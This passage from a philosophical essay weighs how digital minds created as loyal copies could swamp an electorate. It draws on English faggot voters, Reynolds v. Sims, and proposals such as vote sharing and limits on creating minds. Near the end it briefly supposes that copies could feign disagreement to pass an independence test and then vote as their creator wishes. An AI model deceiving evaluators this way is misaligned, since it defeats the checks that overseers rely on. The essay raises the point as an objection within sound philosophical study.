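Tradable licences don't solve this problem, even when they treat would-be creators fairly. Suppose everyone has three licences and taxes pay for the bonds. Ben and Dee happily sell all their licences to Ada, who creates nine minds, while Cal keeps his and creates three. Ada's bloc now has ten of the sixteen votes. Cal created as many minds as he would have under equal shares, but he has lost any say in the result, and Ada's payments to Ben and Dee don't compensate him. Bans on selling votes protect people from a similar harm, since someone who sells a vote affects everyone who didn't.

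### How loyal the copies must be

These figures assume that Ada's minds vote as she does. If all sixteen voters vote independently, Cal's vote decides the result about one time in five under either rule, and his complaint about Ada's bloc no longer applies.

Suppose Ada supports a proposal that Ben, Ben's mind, Cal and Dee oppose. She needs nine votes, including her own, so at least eight of her eleven minds must vote with her.

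| Chance that each mind sides with Ada | Chance that Ada wins |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 98% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 50% | 11% |

Ada would have lost by three votes to one without the new minds. Adding them makes her the likely winner, even if they disagree with her a quarter of the time.

The table treats each mind's decision as independent of the others, which may be wrong for exact copies. An argument that persuades one will probably persuade the rest, so they might all turn against Ada together. Ada would then lose control of the bloc, but the bloc would still control every result, so Cal might see little improvement.

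Rich people have manufactured voters before. From 1430, a man could vote in an English county election if he had freehold land worth forty shillings a year. A landowner could get more votes from the same estate by splitting it into pieces of that value and putting them in the names of relatives or dependants, often on the understanding that they would give the land back. People called these men "faggot voters" (a faggot was a bundle of sticks).

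A law of 1696 voided transfers of land made to multiply votes. A later law under Queen Anne let the new owner keep the land, whatever he had secretly promised. A landlord who transferred land to gain a vote might then lose both the land and his hold over the voter.

Digital minds could have similar protection. If the bond belongs to the new mind and Ada can't take it back, she has less power to threaten that mind, and a secret ballot prevents her from checking how it voted. But these measures only work against pressure. Unlike a faggot voter, who supported his landlord because of the land, an exact copy of Ada supports her candidate because it has her opinions.

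The two cases also differ in what the voter loses. When Parliament voided a sham transfer, the faggot voter was again in the same position as every other man without land. If a society refused to count the votes of Ada's copies, it would deny them something every other adult had.

### Whether existing citizens may object to being outnumbered

Cal might object to the twelve newcomers simply because there were so many, even if they belonged to no bloc. American law offers him little support. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) concerned Alabama, which still distributed legislative seats by the 1900 census. Since then its population had grown from about 1.8 million to 3.2 million, with nearly all the growth in urban counties, where voters had far fewer representatives per person than rural voters did. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that legislators represent "people, not trees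 or acres", and he compared Alabama's system to a law that let some people vote two, five or ten times while others voted once.

The wrong in Alabama was that some votes counted for more than others. Population growth had also made each Alabamian a much smaller share of the state's population, but the Court didn't treat that as a wrong. Its remedy reduced the power of rural voters because they had too much.

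The Court mentioned ballot-box stuffing as another kind of dilution. Ada's minds are more like stuffed ballots if they are only a means for her to vote twelve times. But if they are people with views of their own, they are like the new residents of Alabama's cities, and Cal has to put up with them. The difficulty is that they could be real people, with as much at stake as anyone, and their votes could still be predictable from hers.

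Predictability has been a bad reason to deny people the vote in the past. Opponents of women's suffrage argued that wives would only double or cancel their husbands' votes. Even where a wife voted like her husband, she had her own interest in having a say. Men weren't wronged when women won the vote, though men's share of the electorate fell by about half.

Existing citizens also regularly accept newcomers. Meijers (2022), in *Migrants by plane and migrants by stork*, notes that about 750,000 people a year become French citizens by birth and about 110,000 by naturalisation. France can reject applicants for naturalisation, but it automatically accepts those who are citizens by birth.

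Brezger and Cassee (2016), in *Debate*, argue that this is hard to justify on the usual grounds for excluding immigrants. Some philosophers say that citizens may choose whom to associate with, or may refuse new obligations they haven't agreed to. Others say that citizens own the institutions they have built and maintained. But a baby is also someone the other citizens didn't choose, who brings new obligations and has contributed nothing yet. If these arguments allow a state to refuse membership to immigrants, they seem to allow it to refuse babies too.

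Carnes (2018), in *The Right to Exclude Immigrants*, replies that excluding a baby against its parents' wishes wrongs the parents, who are already citizens. Most immigrants have no such parents in the country. This argument would help a mind that Dee wanted to raise as a child, since Dee could object if the state refused it membership. It would help a company's digital accountants much less, because nobody regards them as family.

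Meijers makes a similar objection about human babies. If membership depends on what the parents want, a baby has a claim to it only if it is wanted. Carnes accepts this and compares the unwanted baby to a child adopted by a family abroad. But Meijers points out that states set high standards for international adoption, which suggests that they already owe something to that particular child. I think Meijers is right, and the point matters even more for the accountants, because a mind that nobody loves needs political protection at least as much as one with a devoted parent.

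An exact copy of Ada may have a better claim than a newborn. Elsewhere in the article, Carnes uses the philosopher Anna Stilz's idea of an occupancy right, a right to stay where you live if your plans depend on it and you are not at fault for being there. The copy would wake up with Ada's friends and a half-finished plan to renovate the kitchen, so from the first day its plans would depend on staying. A right to stay doesn't include a right to vote, but Meijers reports wide agreement, even among defenders of the right to exclude, that a state shouldn't have permanent residents who can never become citizens.

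Cal has a better case if he objects to the speed of the change. A baby takes about eighteen years to become a voter, which gives existing citizens time to teach it and to get used to its generation. Ada's copies could vote the day after she made them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts. Their median forecasts suggested that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds could collectively have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. This suggests that an electorate could change far faster than births have ever changed one, although the forecast is of welfare capacity rather than voters, and the experts expected public support for full civil rights to remain limited.

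A waiting period before new minds can vote would stop Ada from making voters the week before an election, and would give her copies time to grow apart. New Zealand already makes immigrants wait a year to vote in national elections, and Switzerland requires ten years' residence for ordinary naturalisation. A delay would work less well against a patient creator with loyal copies.

A society could also act earlier, by limiting how many minds Ada creates. Meijers distinguishes between policies that prevent newcomers from existing and policies that refuse them citizenship once they exist. With human children, prevention is often more troubling because it can interfere with people's control over their own bodies. That worry mostly doesn't apply to digital minds, so refusing the vote to one that already exists may be worse than preventing its creation.

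Bostrom and Shulman say that once people can mass-produce minds that "reliably support any cause", society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Regulating creation seems better, at least when the limits are fair to would-be creators. The limits would be fair if everyone had an equal share of the minds that may be created and nobody could sell their share. Requiring creators to post a bond would be unfair, because a rich person could still create as many voters as she could pay for.

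### Sharing one vote

If Ada has already created her eleven minds, it is too late to limit their number. Under Shulman and Bostrom's remedy, she and her copies would share one vote, and Ben and his copies would share another. There would then be four votes, one for each original citizen, and Ada's bloc would again hold 25 per cent of the vote.

| Voter | Share of all votes, with one vote each | Size of vote when creators share | Share of all votes when creators share |
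|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, and each of her eleven minds | 6.25% | 1/12 | 2.1% |
| Ben, and his one mind | 6.25% | 1/2 | 12.5% |
| Cal | 6.25% | 1 | 25% |
| Dee | 6.25% | 1 | 25% |

Cal has no complaint now, but Ada's copies do. His vote counts twelve times as much as any of theirs, more than the ten-to-one example in *Reynolds*. Ada can't easily object to losing most of her vote, because she knew the rule when she made the copies. The same may be true of exact copies who remember that choice, but not of newly designed minds.

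Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a software model of a human brain with the abilities of an ordinary adult. The company that makes her sells her work and doesn't let her vote or own property. It also stops her from forming political opinions, in case they annoy customers. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma has a strong interest in helping to decide the political and economic rules that shape her life. They count this treatment as wrongful disenfranchisement, one of ten ways the company is likely to wrong her.

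A twelfth of a vote is better than what Emma gets. But the rules affect each of Ada's copies as much as they affect Cal, so the reason for giving a copy any vote seems to be a reason for giving it a whole one.

The whole vote held by Ada's bloc is what counts if the twelve are one person running many times over, but not if each copy is a new person. Bradley and Saad treat many of the copies of Emma as distinct people, and argue that a benefit to one can't make up for a wrong to another. A copy who disagrees with Ada about a new road gains nothing from the eleven-twelfths of a vote that the others cast for it.

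A compromise might give each created mind part of a vote and let the original citizens keep their whole votes. But if each mind had more than a fifth of a vote, Ada's bloc would have a majority. At exactly a fifth, her bloc would have 3.2 votes and everyone else combined would also have 3.2.

Vote sharing also affects people who have no political ambitions. If Dee raised one child-like mind, she would have to give it half her vote when it grew up, although human parents keep their whole vote no matter how many children they have. The shares could shrink with every generation. If one of Ada's copies made two copies of its own, each of the three would have a thirty-sixth of a vote. A society could limit the rule to exact duplicates, as Shulman and Bostrom had in mind, but then Ada could design slightly different minds that were just as loyal.

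Taking the vote away from created minds might not remove Ada's advantage. Suppose the society elects two representatives from districts with eight residents each, and counts minds as residents although they can't vote. If Ada lives in one district with seven of her minds, she chooses its representative alone, while Ben, Cal and Dee share the other. The original United States Constitution similarly counted three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, which gave extra seats to states that didn't let them vote.

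Under equal shares, though, vote sharing would be harmless. Each creator would share a vote with three minds, so all sixteen people would have a quarter of a vote each. Sharing is unfair to copies only when some creators make more of them than others. So under the wealth requirement, society must choose between an electorate that Ada controls and one in which her copies have less than an equal say.

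Shulman and Bostrom also discuss how to make it less dangerous to be outnumbered. Society could create a very large majority of digital minds who have good lives and want to preserve an arrangement that protects humans. Cal might then be safe even with a tiny share of the votes. But these minds would also be a voting bloc, loyal to a constitution rather than to Ada. Shulman and Bostrom ask how we would feel about shaping human children in the same way. Parents and schools already pass on values, but engineering a child's genes to produce a particular disposition would be much more controversial. A society that designed its digital citizens this way could hardly call the votes of Ada's minds suspect because somebody had designed them.

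### Voters who split and merge

So far there have been exactly sixteen voters, but with digital minds the number may be unclear. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could be a person even if it had no feelings, as long as it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life. They don't think any current system qualifies. One that did would be entitled to full political rights, but they doubt that society could just extend the existing rules to it. "One person, one vote" works for humans because each of us has one body and stays a single individual. An artificial person might split into many duplicates and later merge back into one, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no clear answer to how many people that would be.

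Suppose Ada is a digital mind who splits into twelve on the morning of an election. All twelve vote, and they merge again in the evening. She gets twelve votes if officials count people at the polling station, but should get only one if they count the night before or the night after. Officials could require a voter to have existed separately for a year, but then Ada could split a year in advance. The rule would also make two duplicates who had lived apart for eleven months share a vote or have none, even if they had come to disagree about nearly everything.

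Vote sharing has an advantage here because officials don't need to know how many Adas there are. She started with one vote, and her copies share it however often they split.

Merging is harder to deal with. Suppose Ada, Cal and Dee merge into one mind. If it keeps all their votes, it has three out of four, and Ada could gain control by persuading people to merge with her instead of by making copies. If it gets only one vote, it ties with Ben, and the three have lost their majority by merging, even if they had agreed about everything beforehand.

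If officials weighted votes by how independent each mind is, they would have to examine people's political beliefs before deciding how much those beliefs should count. A copy that had developed its own opinions might get a whole vote, and one that still thought like Ada a small part of one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that it would be insulting to make prospective citizens prove that they have the right inner states, and a test of political independence seems open to the same objection. Cheating would also be easy, because Ada's copies could disagree with her about everything until they had passed the test and then vote for her.
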